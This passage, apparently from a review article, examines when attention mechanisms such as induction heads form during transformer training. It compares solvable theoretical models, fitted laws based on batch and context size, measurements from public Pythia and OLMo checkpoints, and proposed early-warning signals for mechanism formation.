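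The time on the plateau should grow as L√d, apart from a logarithm. In simulations of this simplified network, Zucchet and colleagues measured growth as L^0.99 d^0.49. If the relevant token appears B times in a sequence, the plateau is B times shorter, because uniform attention then puts B times as much weight on that token.

Repeating one particular token across sequences also shortens the plateau. If that token replaces the relevant token in a fraction p of the sequences, the plateau's length is divided by √(p²d + (1 − p)²). For d = 64 and p = 0.2, this makes it about 44% shorter. The output weights learn the repeated token quickly, which teaches the network where to attend and so makes the rest of the function easier to learn. The advantage is temporary because the later stages of training take longer. In more realistic networks, too much repetition also leads to overfitting.

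Other models learn their parts in a similar order. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) analyzes a one-layer recall network whose weights start at zero. The feed-forward weights, which process each token separately, learn first, followed by the matrix that transforms the copied information, while attention is still almost uniform. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) finds that when all weights start at a small scale ε, the weights other than the query and key weights align within a time proportional to log(1/ε). During this time, the query and key weights, which determine attention, stay close to their initial size.

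### A transformer that composes permutations

Forner, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought State Tracking in a Solvable Transformer Model*, studied how a network learns attention and the computation that depends on it in a task with several steps. The prompt lists L permutations of N states and then a starting state. The network has to apply the permutations in order and write each new state. For example, if the starting state is 2 and the first permutation sends 2 to 5, the network writes 5 and then applies the second permutation to 5. At each step, an attention head has to fetch the right permutation from a fixed distance back. A separate logic module then applies that permutation's trainable matrix to the current state.

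Three order parameters describe training. A is the average attention on the correct permutation, R is the overlap of the learned matrices with the correct ones, and S is their overlap with the matrices of the other permutations. If there are K possible permutations, then for large N and K they follow

dA/dt = c g L A(1 − A)(R − S)

dR/dt = g [A + (1 − A)/K]

dS/dt = g (1 − A)/K

Here c depends on the initial weights, and g shrinks as the predictions become correct. Training starts with A = 1/L and R = S = 0, so attention doesn't move at first. R and S rise together, which means each matrix learns a blend of all the permutations. R grows slightly faster than S, by an amount gA, and once it is far enough ahead, attention shifts to the correct permutation. This shift makes R grow faster.

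The solutions closely matched simulations averaged over 100 seeds. The equations replace the network's individual outputs with averages. The architecture is also far more restricted than a standard transformer, with fixed token embeddings and a purpose-built logic module.

Forner and colleagues also calculated how often the network gets the final state right. If it gets each step right with probability ρ, the final accuracy is approximately

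1/N + ((N − 1)/N) × [(Nρ − 1)/(N − 1)]^L

For 10 states and 20 steps, raising ρ from 0.80 to 0.95 to 0.99 increases the final accuracy from 11% to 39% to 82%. Schaeffer and colleagues described this effect for scores that require a whole answer to be correct. But the attention A has no such requirement and also rises quickly after a flat start, so the scoring is not the only source of abruptness. The predicted rise in final accuracy came slightly too early because the calculation held the spread of the network's outputs constant, whereas it increased in the simulations.

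### Which timings carry over

The table compares four of these models.

| Model | Learned first | Learned last | How the wait grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muşat and colleagues, induction head | Output | Copying | Square of the number of pairs |
| Zucchet and colleagues, one relevant token | Output weights | Attention | Sequence length times √d, with a logarithm |
| Sagitova and colleagues, several features | Constant feature | Weakest varying feature | Logarithm of the input dimension |
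| Forner and colleagues, permutations | Blend of permutations | Attention to the correct one | No simple formula |

In every model where trainable weights process the retrieved information, those weights begin to learn before attention does. In the models with several features or input directions, the network learns the strongest ones first. How the waiting time grows, in contrast, depends on the task and the network. Zucchet and colleagues trained an almost standard two-layer transformer with Adam on a more realistic version of their task, and the waiting time grew as L^0.80 d^1.29. Doubling d therefore made it about 2.4 times as long, compared with 1.4 times in the simplified network. The optimizer, the architecture and details of the task all affected these exponents. Plain gradient descent was much slower than Adam, and its waiting time grew faster with the difficulty of the task.

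Their second experiment is the closest test of the square law. A transformer read a list of paired tokens from a fixed vocabulary and had to recall the partner of a repeated token, which it could do with an induction head. The time to reach 5% accuracy grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25 and the vocabulary size to the power 0.79. The first exponent is close to Muşat and colleagues' value of 2, but the difference matters for extrapolation. Going from 16 to 128 pairs would multiply the time by 64 with an exponent of 2 and by 108 with an exponent of 2.25. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent is high because two attention layers have to learn together and each adds to the exponent.

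Both layers learned in a single transition in this experiment, whereas Muşat and colleagues proved that the second layer learns first. The results may be compatible, since copying follows quickly in the proof once the second layer has formed. Abrupt learning doesn't require two attention layers. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) reports it in a one-layer transformer that learns to classify from examples in the prompt.

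Repetition shortened the time to emergence in the recall task too, by up to a factor of 4 when items repeated within a sequence and 2 when they repeated across sequences. Muşat and colleagues had suggested that clusters of repeated items, which are common in language, could act like a shorter context. Applying their law to real text would require estimating this effective length, because the context window could be much longer.

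Whether heads learn in separate stages also depends on modeling choices that theorists often make for convenience, and on the optimizer. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) reports that Zhang, Singh and colleagues found markedly different training paths when they merged the query and key matrices into one. Muşat and colleagues use a merged matrix, as does *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026). *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that all heads in the linear-attention model learn at the same time under an idealized form of Muon, an optimizer that makes updates of similar size in all directions of a weight matrix. The separate learning times calculated for ordinary gradient descent would therefore be wrong for a network trained this way.

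## Do the predictions hold in real language models, and how much is chance?

The induction head allows the most direct comparison between theory and practice, because researchers have established when it emerges both in solvable models and in language models trained on ordinary text. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) looked for the settings that determine when it emerges. They trained GPT-2-type models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters, each on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size B, the number of sequences in each update, and the context size C, the number of tokens in each sequence.

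For each model, they saved 30 checkpoints and recorded the highest prefix-matching score of any head at each one. They fitted a straight line to each of the curve's three parts: the flat start, the steep rise and the final plateau. The emergence point is where the first line meets the second, so it marks the start of the rise rather than the point where the score passes a chosen level.

### A fitted law for induction heads

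No induction head formed in models with a context of 16 tokens or fewer. To the remaining models, and six public Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula

updates until emergence = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

With a context of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates (46 million tokens) for a batch size of 16 and 780 updates (410 million tokens) for a batch size of 512. With larger batches, the head therefore forms after fewer updates but more tokens. A token count like the 2.5 to 5 billion that Olsson and colleagues observed doesn't apply to a model trained with a different batch size.

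In a regression that included model size, a hundredfold increase in parameters changed the estimated number of updates by only about 1%, though the 95% confidence interval ranged from 45% fewer to 78% more. All the evidence above 350 million parameters comes from Pythia models, which share the same batch size and context size.

The correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts overstates the law's accuracy. Both counts are a number of updates multiplied by B and C, so they would correlate even if the law predicted the updates poorly. In a stricter test, Aoyama and colleagues predicted the number of updates for models they had left out of the fit, and the law explained 77–93% of the variation.

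They also repeated six of the settings with three seeds each. The table shows their results converted from logarithms, which appear to be in base 10.

| Batch size | Context size | Updates by the law | Measured updates (mean of three seeds) | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 15% |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 16% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 7% |
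| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 2% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 5% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 8% |

The number of updates before the head emerges varies little between seeds, but it differs from the law's prediction by up to 58%. It also levels off at large context lengths and batch sizes. Doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 cut the number of updates by 11%, where the law predicts 35%. Quadrupling the batch from 128 to 512 cut it by 16% instead of 40%. The power law is therefore an approximation within the tested range, and for much larger batches it would probably predict the head too early.

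### How much repetition the text needs

An induction head is useful only if the text repeats itself. Aoyama and colleagues describe repetition with two numbers. The frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. The reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of these, A and E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

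The team generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real web text, imposed 60 combinations of frequency and reliability on it, and trained one model on each. By their fitted formula, the best prefix-matching score reaches 0.5 when

reliability = 0.156 / frequency^0.378

If 10% of tokens are repeats, about 37% of those repeats have to be reliable for a head to form. If half of all tokens are repeats, 20% is enough. Reliability matters more than frequency, and at 10% reliability no head formed however often tokens recurred. Near this threshold, other properties of language also mattered. In one such setting, heads formed only when a few tokens were very common and the vocabulary was divided into categories of similar words. Solvable models with equally common, interchangeable tokens leave out both properties.

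The boundary doesn't transfer directly to real text. In 64-token stretches of the web text, the average frequency was 17% and the average reliability was 7%. The formula gives a score near zero for these values, yet models with a context of 64 tokens formed induction heads. Repetition in real text is uneven, with a standard deviation in reliability larger than its average, so a minority of very repetitive passages may be enough for the heads to form.

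### Why longer contexts bring the head forward

In Muşat and colleagues' solvable model, doubling the context length quadruples the time an induction head takes to emerge, but in the law fitted to experiments, it cuts the number of updates by 35%. Several differences between the two settings could explain this disagreement.

One is the number of tokens per update. At a fixed batch size, a longer context puts more tokens in each update, which makes the gradient less noisy. The solvable model averages over all possible sequences at every step, so its gradient has no noise to reduce. The law gives a rough estimate of this effect. Doubling the batch size, which doubles the tokens per update, cuts the number of updates by 23%. Doubling the context while halving the batch size, which keeps the tokens per update fixed, cuts it by only 16%. In the fits to the three-seed experiments, the 16% figure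 falls to about 8%. So most of the benefit of a longer context seems to come from the extra tokens.

How much a larger batch helps depends on the task. In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) trained a small transformer to choose among several possible answers to a cue, using a second input that identifies the right one. Increasing the batch from 32 to 512 shortened the wait by a factor of 23, from 23,200 steps to 1,000, while the number of examples processed stayed between 410,000 and 742,000. Under Aoyama and colleagues' law, the same 16-fold increase reduces the number of updates by a factor of only 2.8. The law also omits the learning rate, which determines the timescale in most solvable models, because Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak learning rate for all their models. In Sahasrabudhe's task, a higher learning rate made the wait longer, contrary to the usual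 theoretical result.

Longer stretches of real text also contain more repetition. As the length of the web text increases from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the average frequency rises from 17% to 46% and the reliability from 7% to 14%. The share of tokens that complete a repeated pair therefore grows roughly fivefold, and the network can learn from each of them. By contrast, Muşat and colleagues' sequences contain exactly one repeated item, whatever their length.

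The solvable model does capture how the right token becomes harder to find among more alternatives. Baherwani and colleagues tested this effect more directly with cellular automata, in which a rule computes each cell of a new row from three neighboring cells in the row above. The transformer reads the rows as one long sequence and has to learn which cells to attend to. When they widened the rows but kept the number of tokens per update fixed, the plateau in the loss became longer. With 512 cells per row, no model made progress in 10,000 steps. When they biased the attention scores towards the right cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every width.

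Adding rows shortened the plateau at first, because extra rows help the network infer which rule applies, but adding still more lengthened it again. Something similar may happen in language models. In one series of runs with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that the head emerged later at the largest context sizes. They suggest that the gains from extra tokens and repetition level off while the search keeps getting harder, but they don't know whether the reversal is systematic. If they are right, the theory's square law and the fitted law each describe only part of the relationship, and a forecaster would need to know which part dominates at a given context size.

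### Dates from public checkpoints

The law predicts about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens, for Pythia's batch size of 1,024 and context of 2,048. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) provides a partly independent check using three public models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which sends each token through only some of its weights. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the correct token at least 50 times as strongly as to an average token.

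In the main set of checkpoints, Pythia had at least three such heads by 6 billion tokens, OLMo by 23 billion and OLMoE by 20 billion. These figures are upper limits, because the heads may have formed at any time since the previous checkpoint. For OLMoE, 20 billion tokens is the first published checkpoint. In a separate analysis of Pythia, Xu found a head well above the cutoff at step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. The strongest head in the finished model was still far below the cutoff at step 512, or 1.1 billion tokens. At least one head had therefore passed the cutoff several billion tokens earlier than the 6 billion in the main set. This earlier timing agrees reasonably well with the law, which predicts when the rise starts, not when a head becomes strong.

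The heads that carry out induction also change during training. Of all the heads that were in either the first set to pass the cutoff or the set in the finished model, only about a third were in both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads fell from more than 150 times the average attention to at most 3 times. A forecast can therefore be right about when induction appears but wrong about which heads will perform it at the end.

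Xu also tracked attention sinks, which are heads that attend mainly to the first token of the text. Their share of all heads in OLMo jumped from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion training tokens, whereas in OLMoE it rose gradually. Xu reports that both models were trained on the same dataset and attributes the difference to the architecture. If so, we can't tell from the data alone whether a change will look abrupt. But the two OLMo checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, so even the jump may have been fairly slow.

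### Moving the date by changing the data

Checkpoints can show when a head forms, but testing what would have delayed it requires retraining the model. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) used the gradients of the loss and of a head's score to estimate how strongly each training sample affects that head in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They then retrained the models, removing or repeating the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, during the period when the heads emerge.

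Removing these samples delayed or weakened induction heads, and repeating them made the heads appear earlier. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had almost no effect. The most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as computer code, LaTeX, XML and strings of meaningless characters. These results fit Zucchet and colleagues' calculation that repetition shortens the plateau. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiment with natural text, by contrast, more repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster but had no statistically significant effect on when the rise began.

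No particular batch of text seems to trigger the change. In the 14-million-parameter model, influential samples were spread evenly through training. When Chen and colleagues replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400–1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later periods, the replacements also worked better than random samples. The heads kept developing when the team ignored 95% of the samples in this window. The fitted law makes this less surprising, because it predicts that a batch one-twentieth the size needs only about three times as many updates.

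Models with added or removed samples eventually reached similar scores, so the interventions mainly changed when the mechanism formed rather than whether it did. A dynamical theory describes this timing.

### Syntactic heads and the size of the dataset

In all these experiments, the amount of data and the number of updates increase together. Catteau and colleagues separated the two by training a small version of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words, on fixed datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences. Each sequence had 128 tokens, so the largest dataset contained about 7.7 million tokens. For each dataset size, they trained five models with different random seeds and evaluated each model at the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text.

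They looked for syntactic heads, which link a word to the word it depends on grammatically, such as an object to its verb. They took 1,000 newspaper sentences with known grammar and counted how often a head's strongest attention linked the right pair. The best head's score stayed low on small datasets and rose sharply over a characteristic range of dataset sizes, where the loss on held-out text also changed abruptly. Models trained on too little data began to overfit before syntactic heads appeared.

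The pattern resembles the team's solvable model, in which heads specialize at a critical ratio, α, of examples to input dimensions. But Catteau and colleagues note that experiments on finite networks can't by themselves establish a true transition. They used one model size, so they couldn't check whether the rise gets steeper in larger models. It is also unclear how to calculate α for BERT, since it could plausibly depend on the number of sequences, tokens or weights.

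The theory describes the solution with the lowest regularized training loss, but the team stopped at the best checkpoint instead of training to convergence, which makes the comparison less direct. The critical amount of data therefore depends partly on the learning rate, although heads specialized at all four learning rates the team tried, with two seeds each. The solvable model predicts that features of different strengths emerge in order, strongest first. This experiment doesn't show that order, because the four most common grammatical relations appeared at about the same dataset size.

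The scores varied more between seeds near the rise than elsewhere. Catteau and colleagues suggest that such variation could help locate a transition, because physical systems become very sensitive to small disturbances near a second-order transition. The same pattern would arise if each run either formed the heads or didn't, and the share that formed them grew with the amount of data. The full distribution of outcomes could distinguish these explanations, but an average over five seeds can't.

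### Two groups of outcomes

Zhao and colleagues collected such distributions, though they varied model size more than the amount of data. In their addition experiments, the success rate mostly rose gradually with model size.

There was also a more definite threshold at 3 layers or, in models of fixed depth, at 2 attention heads per layer, where some runs could first handle longer sums. At these sizes the outcomes split abruptly into two groups, but most runs still failed. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity for the task. Even a theory that correctly calculated this minimum would give a size at which most runs fail.

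The share of multiple-choice questions in the training text also affected how often language models succeeded when they were retrained after their last layers were reset. At 5%, most of the 80 runs of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored at least as well as guessing. A model three times as large reached that level in every run at 10%.

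These results describe the end of training, not when each run succeeds. If runs acquire a capability at different times, stopping them all at the same step can split them into two groups. Suppose the capability appears abruptly at a random step between 50,000 and 200,000. If training stops at step 143,000, as it does for Pythia, about 62% of the runs will have the capability and the rest will show almost no sign of it, though all of them would have it by step 200,000. Final scores alone can't show whether Zhao and colleagues' failed runs would have succeeded with more training or had settled permanently on a different solution.

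### Scattered dates and the attention bottleneck

Baherwani and colleagues tested whether Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters could finish repeating a string of numbers. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds succeeded, but at widely scattered training steps. Larger models learned this task earlier on average, whereas Aoyama and colleagues found that size had no effect on when induction heads emerge.

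To find out what changed, the team compared the first checkpoint that gave the right answer with the one before it. They copied attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one and changed nothing else. Copying the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, reports that two heads were enough for most of the gain in the number task. One attended to the previous token, and the other found the token to copy. The rest of the earlier checkpoint could already use the information once attention supplied it. This matches many of the solvable models, where attention learns late.

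*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* compares attention heads to lottery tickets, each with a chance of finding the right pattern. On this account, larger models succeed earlier because they have more heads. The evidence comes partly from a synthetic task in which each output bit is the parity of s bits out of 16, and the network must learn which bits to attend to. Adding heads consistently lowered the final loss. The task was hardest when s was close to 8. There are 12,870 possible sets of bits for s = 8, compared with 560 for s = 3.

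This doesn't show that training searches at random. The task is a form of sparse parity, and Barak and colleagues found that networks learning sparse parity make steady hidden progress instead of searching at random. More heads could also help by making it more likely that one starts out favorably aligned. But extra units shortened the wait only slightly in the solvable two-layer networks, so this effect may be too small to explain the difference between model sizes.

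### Does a head have a steadier date than an answer?

Aoyama and colleagues' dates typically varied by about 10% between seeds, while Baherwani and colleagues' were spread over much of training, possibly because the two teams measured different things. Aoyama and colleagues used a prefix-matching score, which averages one head's attention over many positions in random sequences. Baherwani and colleagues dated a model's first correct answer to a single prompt. To answer correctly, the model needs suitable heads and a tendency to use them on that prompt, and the heads' output has to outweigh every competing prediction.

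Several results support this explanation. The dates differed between prompts of the same task, even within one model. In seven of the ten 410-million-parameter models, the 16 most important heads for different number strings overlapped about five times as much as random selections would. The models seem to use many of the same heads on different prompts but start relying on them at different times. The timing also varied with the type of prompt. Even small models learned early in training to complete a word that had already appeared in the text, although this relies on the same kind of copying.

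Aoyama and colleagues' data also show a delay between the head's appearance and the models' ability to complete repeated sequences accurately. They fitted a separate law to accuracy on this task. For a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024, that law gives about 9,200 updates, more than three times the 2,800 for the prefix-matching score. Both figures come from the same models, so a difference in training can't explain the gap.

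The narrow spread may also partly reflect the spacing of the checkpoints. In all six settings with three seeds, the gap between checkpoints near the emergence point was larger than the standard deviation between seeds. At a batch size of 128, checkpoints were 100 million tokens apart, and the head emerged at about 127 million. Fitting lines to the whole curve can locate a bend between two checkpoints, but runs measured at the same few points may appear to agree more closely than they do. Baherwani and colleagues also used coarse checkpoints, but the emergence dates they report vary far more than the gaps between checkpoints could explain.

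Internal mechanisms don't always emerge at a consistent time across seeds either. In Sahasrabudhe's task, the waiting time had a standard deviation of 22–71% of its average across seeds, although every run had to learn the same rule. Solvable models suggest one reason why tasks differ. Near a saddle, the wait depends on chance alignment in the initial weights, whereas in Muşat and colleagues' induction task, the loss slopes downward from the start. Ordinary text contains many repeated pairs, so it may provide a similarly steady signal for induction heads, while the timing of a rarer attention pattern would depend more on chance.

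A more direct test would be to measure both the prefix-matching score and the answers to many prompts in the same ten Pythia seeds. The public checkpoints can be used to date the answers, but not to date the induction heads precisely, because the heads seem to become strong between steps 512 and 1,000 in the one-billion-parameter model and there are no public checkpoints in between.

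## Is there a measurable warning before a mechanism forms?

Lavie and colleagues argue from their work on copying heads that the type of transition determines whether anyone can predict a mechanism's formation. Fluctuations grow as a second-order transition approaches, which gives advance warning. A first-order transition gives none, so they call the onset of copying in softmax attention "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". A month later, Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, reported forecasts of when induction heads form and called them a direct counterexample. Settling such a dispute requires knowing whether a proposed signal is a precursor, which changes before the mechanism forms, or only changes at the same time.

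### Why fluctuations grow before some transitions

The curve s(m) from the first section is lowest at the most probable value of the order parameter m. Individual networks scatter around that value, and they scatter more if the curve is flatter near it. The typical deviation is 1/√(Λ × curvature), where Λ grows with the size of the system.

The first section's two example curves, a m² + m⁴ and a m² − m⁴ + m⁶, both have a curvature of 2a at m = 0. With Λ = 10,000, the typical deviation from zero is therefore 0.010 for both at a = 0.5. For the first curve, the deviation grows to 0.058 at the continuous transition, where a = 0. The lowest point of the second curve jumps at a = 0.25, when the deviation is still only 0.014. Someone who compared many networks would therefore notice the continuous transition coming but would see little sign of the jump.

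The amount of warning depends on how much the valley has flattened by the time of the jump. The table applies Lavie and colleagues' formula for softmax attention to the setting of their main experiment, with sequences of 25 tokens. It covers the valley near uniform attention up to 275 sequences, just before copying becomes the better solution.

| Training sequences | Attention on preceding token | Curvature (no data = 1) | Typical fluctuation (no data = 1) |
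|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 4.2% | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| 200 | 4.7% | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| 250 | 5.2% | 0.51 | 1.40 |
| 275 | 5.7% | 0.36 | 1.67 |

There is some warning in this setting, since fluctuations grow by two-thirds and attention to the preceding token rises slowly. But with sequences of 1,000 tokens, the valley is only about 4% flatter at the jump than with no data, and fluctuations grow by about 2%. The claim that nothing changes beforehand is therefore nearly true for long sequences but too strong for the networks that Lavie and colleagues trained. In their appendix, they say more cautiously that there "need not be a smooth precursor in the order parameter itself".

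### From more data to more training

Each row of the table describes a separate network trained on a different number of sequences. During a run on a fixed training set, the valleys stay fixed while the network moves. Whether there is a warning in such a run depends on what delays the network.

If the network starts in the valley near uniform attention when copying is already better, it is in a metastable state, and only noise can push it over the barrier. The chance of escape is then roughly the same at every step, even after 10,000 steps in the valley. One could predict the average time to escape, but no measurement would show when a particular network will do so. The onset of copying would then be unpredictable in training too, though for a reason that Lavie and colleagues' equilibrium calculation doesn't cover.

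Many plateaus are saddles instead, as in the two-layer networks of Saad and Solla. Near such a saddle, the order parameter grows by a constant factor per step long before the loss visibly falls, so anyone who knows which quantity to measure can forecast its growth. For example, if the order parameter is 0.01 at step 1,000 and 0.02 at step 1,100, and it keeps doubling every 100 steps, it will reach 0.5 at about step 1,560.

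The plateau in Sahasrabudhe's task, where a second input selects the right answer among several, is a saddle. Throughout the plateau, the loss curved slightly downward in one direction, with a curvature of about −0.005, compared with 2.8 in the direction of strongest upward curvature. More gradient noise also lengthened the plateau, whereas noise should help a network escape from a valley. The negative curvature showed that the network could leave the plateau, but not when it would.

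Another of Sahasrabudhe's measurements did give an early warning. It is the increase in loss when the selecting inputs are shuffled, which shows whether the network has begun to use them. On average, the increase became detectable about halfway through the wait. At the halfway point, none of 200 groups of inputs had reached 80% accuracy. The lead varied considerably between settings, most of which had only one seed. The measurement also requires knowing which input matters.

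### Dating the induction head from its first part

Dong uses the copying head, the first part of the induction circuit, as the precursor. From public checkpoints, Dong recorded the training step at which the best copying head and the best induction head in each model first scored above 0.5. In five Pythia models, the induction head's step was about 1.241 times the copying head's. For example, if the copying head passes 0.5 at step 600, the induction head should pass it at about step 745.

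Dong then fixed this ratio and applied it to six other Pythia models. The median error was 5%, and all six predictions were within a preset margin of 25%. In OLMo 1B, a model with a different architecture and training data, the ratio was 1.244.

A second version used only the copying score at step 512, after 0.36% of training, when none of the models had begun to show induction. Its median error was 12.8%. This forecast is more convincing because the next public checkpoint is at step 1,000, and Dong estimated the dates in between by interpolation. If a copying head passes 0.5 in that gap, estimating when it did so requires the step-1,000 checkpoint, and by then the induction head may already have formed. The 5% figure also depends on how the dates are defined. With other cutoffs and interpolation methods, the median error ranged from 4.4% to 13.0%.

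The six test models were similar to the five used to fit the ratio. Five were counterparts trained on a deduplicated version of the data, and only the one-billion-parameter model was outside the fitted range of sizes. All Pythia models share the batch size and context size that determine the date in Aoyama and colleagues' law, so the average date of the first five models might also have been a good forecast. Dong compared the copying head with 200 randomly chosen heads. Predictions based on the random heads were off by 42.5%, against 8.7% for the copying head. A simpler baseline, which assumes that both heads pass 0.5 at the same step, would be only about 19% too early with a ratio of 1.241.

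Dong forecast only the induction head, and earlier research had already established that the copying head comes first. For other capabilities, Dong removes heads one at a time from a model that has just acquired the capability, then uses earlier checkpoints to find which of the necessary heads formed first. This procedure recovered the known circuits in 10 of 11 cases. Because it needs a model that already has the capability, it could provide a precursor only for later training runs, not for the first.

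### The rate law behind the ratio

Dong derives the ratio from a law for the rate at which a circuit forms:

rate = N × ν × σ(c) × e^(−βK) − D

Here N is the number of heads that could take on a missing role, ν is how often training makes an attempt, and K is the number of missing parts. The factor σ(c) grows with the share c of relevant data, and D is the rate at which training destroys what has formed.

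The exponential follows from the assumption that an incomplete circuit provides no benefit, so all missing parts have to align in the same attempt. If each part aligns with probability p, all K align with probability p^K, which is e^(−βK) for β = −ln p. A circuit with K parts should then take e^(β(K−1)) times as long to form as its first part. For the two-part induction circuit, this ratio is e^β, so a value of 1.241 gives β ≈ 0.22.

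β was fitted to this ratio, so the induction forecasts test only whether the ratio is stable, not whether the law is exponential. The evidence for the exponential comes mainly from small networks that learned parities. Networks that already had two parts of a five-part circuit took 5,412 steps to complete it, and networks with no parts of a three-part circuit took 4,550. Both groups were missing three parts, so the law predicts equal waits, though the uncertainty in the measurements was large. In another task, networks that were supposed to learn three or more parts found a shortcut with only two, and Dong withdrew that task's estimate of how much each missing part lengthens the wait.

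The law fits real language models less well. A β of 0.22 means that each part has about an 80% chance of aligning on each attempt, so alignment is not a rare coincidence. Dong accepts that these models don't search blindly, because parts that are useful on their own, like the copying head, form early. The direct measurements cover circuits of two to four parts, and over that range an exponential, a power law and a straight line fit about equally well.

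Dong also assumes that waits are memoryless, like the escape from a valley described above. If the wait between the copying head and the induction head were memoryless, forecasts from a fixed ratio would typically be off by about 13%. The measured error was 5%, which suggests a steadier process, but six closely related models are too few to be sure.

### A minimum share of relevant data

To test what makes the circuit form, Dong took Pythia models that did not yet have it and continued training them on ordinary text mixed with passages of repeated tokens. In the 70-million-parameter model, the circuit never formed in 12 runs where these passages made up 26% or less of the mix, but it formed in four of five runs at 28%. At 20%, processing eight times as many tokens per step did not help. By contrast, in most of the solvable models in earlier sections, a larger training set eventually makes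 the mechanism favorable.

Dong explains the threshold as a competition between the relevant passages and the rest of the text. Each part of the circuit is useful only if the others are present, so the relevant passages push extremely weakly towards completing a circuit that has barely formed. Meanwhile, the rest of the text pushes the heads towards other uses. Below the minimum share of relevant passages, the rest of the text has the stronger influence at every stage. Above it, a circuit that has formed far enough keeps growing. In small networks, the threshold appeared only if there was always more to learn from the remaining data. There was no threshold when the filler was random tokens.

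The minimum share fell to about 17% in the 410-million-parameter model. These percentages don't apply to ordinary pretraining, where Pythia models form induction heads without added repetition. Dong's runs processed far less text than ordinary pretraining, and Dong expects that in much longer runs below the threshold, circuits would form briefly and then dissolve.

The timing of the relevant data also mattered. When Dong included the repeated passages from the start, the circuit took 506 steps to form. When 600 or 1,200 steps of plain text came first, it took about 1,110. After 3,600 steps of plain text, it did not form within another 4,400. The model's declining ability to learn the circuit was not visible in the loss on held-out text, which fell smoothly from 5.46 to 1.63. It was visible in the heads' attention patterns, which became more concentrated as the delay grew, with a correlation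 of 0.93. Resetting the query and key weights restored the ability in all six runs, but resetting the value and output weights did so in none.

The last part of the study added noise to the weights. Induction circuits stopped working at roughly a fifth of the noise that copying heads could withstand.

### Do the two claims conflict?

Lavie and colleagues' claim is about the copying head, which Dong uses as the precursor. Dong's ratio predicts when the second part of the circuit will form once the first has formed, but not when the first will form. Both claims could therefore be right. The copying head could form without warning and then serve as a warning for the induction head, though a short one, at about 24% of the training time up to that point.

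The forecast from step 512 is harder to reconcile with a copying head that appears without warning. If each model had either no copying head or a complete one at that step, its copying score would be little help in predicting when the induction head forms. The score therefore probably rises gradually enough during training to be measured partway through its rise. This is compatible with a jump in the best solution as the training set grows, since that jump is between separately trained networks.

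Dong also presents the forecasts as a counterexample to the randomly scattered dates that Baherwani and colleagues found. But those dates mark when correct answers appeared, not when heads formed, and Dong did not test whether the copying head predicts differences between seeds. In the run that Baherwani and colleagues examined most closely, the copying head and the head that finds the token to repeat both went from nearly uniform attention to a clear pattern between the same two checkpoints. If the copying head formed first in that run, it did so by less than the gap between checkpoints, which is 1,000 steps for most of training.

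### Signals from the shape of the loss

Other researchers have looked for signals that don't require knowing the circuit's first part. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked one such signal, the local learning coefficient, in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. It is the complexity λ in the first section's score nL + λ log n, measured around the network's current weights. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which studies models in which many different weights give the same predictions.

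The coefficient λ describes how quickly the volume of nearby weights with almost the same loss shrinks as the tolerance ε decreases. This volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ. For a single weight x with loss x², weights within the tolerance lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ = 1/2. For the flatter loss x⁴, λ = 1/4. In a real network, researchers estimate λ by sampling weights near the current ones and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

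Hoogland and colleagues estimated this coefficient throughout training in a two-layer language model with three million parameters. They divided training into five stages at the points where the coefficient's curve was briefly flat. Copying heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, and runs with other seeds had similar stages. The coefficient marked these changes but did not predict them, because one can recognize a flat point in a smoothed curve only after the curve starts to move again, and cannot tell from it what will form next. In a second model, trained on a regression task, ordinary measures of curvature showed no clear boundaries between stages.

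Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied the same language model with susceptibilities, which physicists use to measure how a material responds to a small disturbance. For small random changes to the weights, they calculate the covariance between the change in the overall loss due to a single attention head and the change in the loss on a particular token relative to the average. A negative susceptibility suggests that the head helps predict that token.

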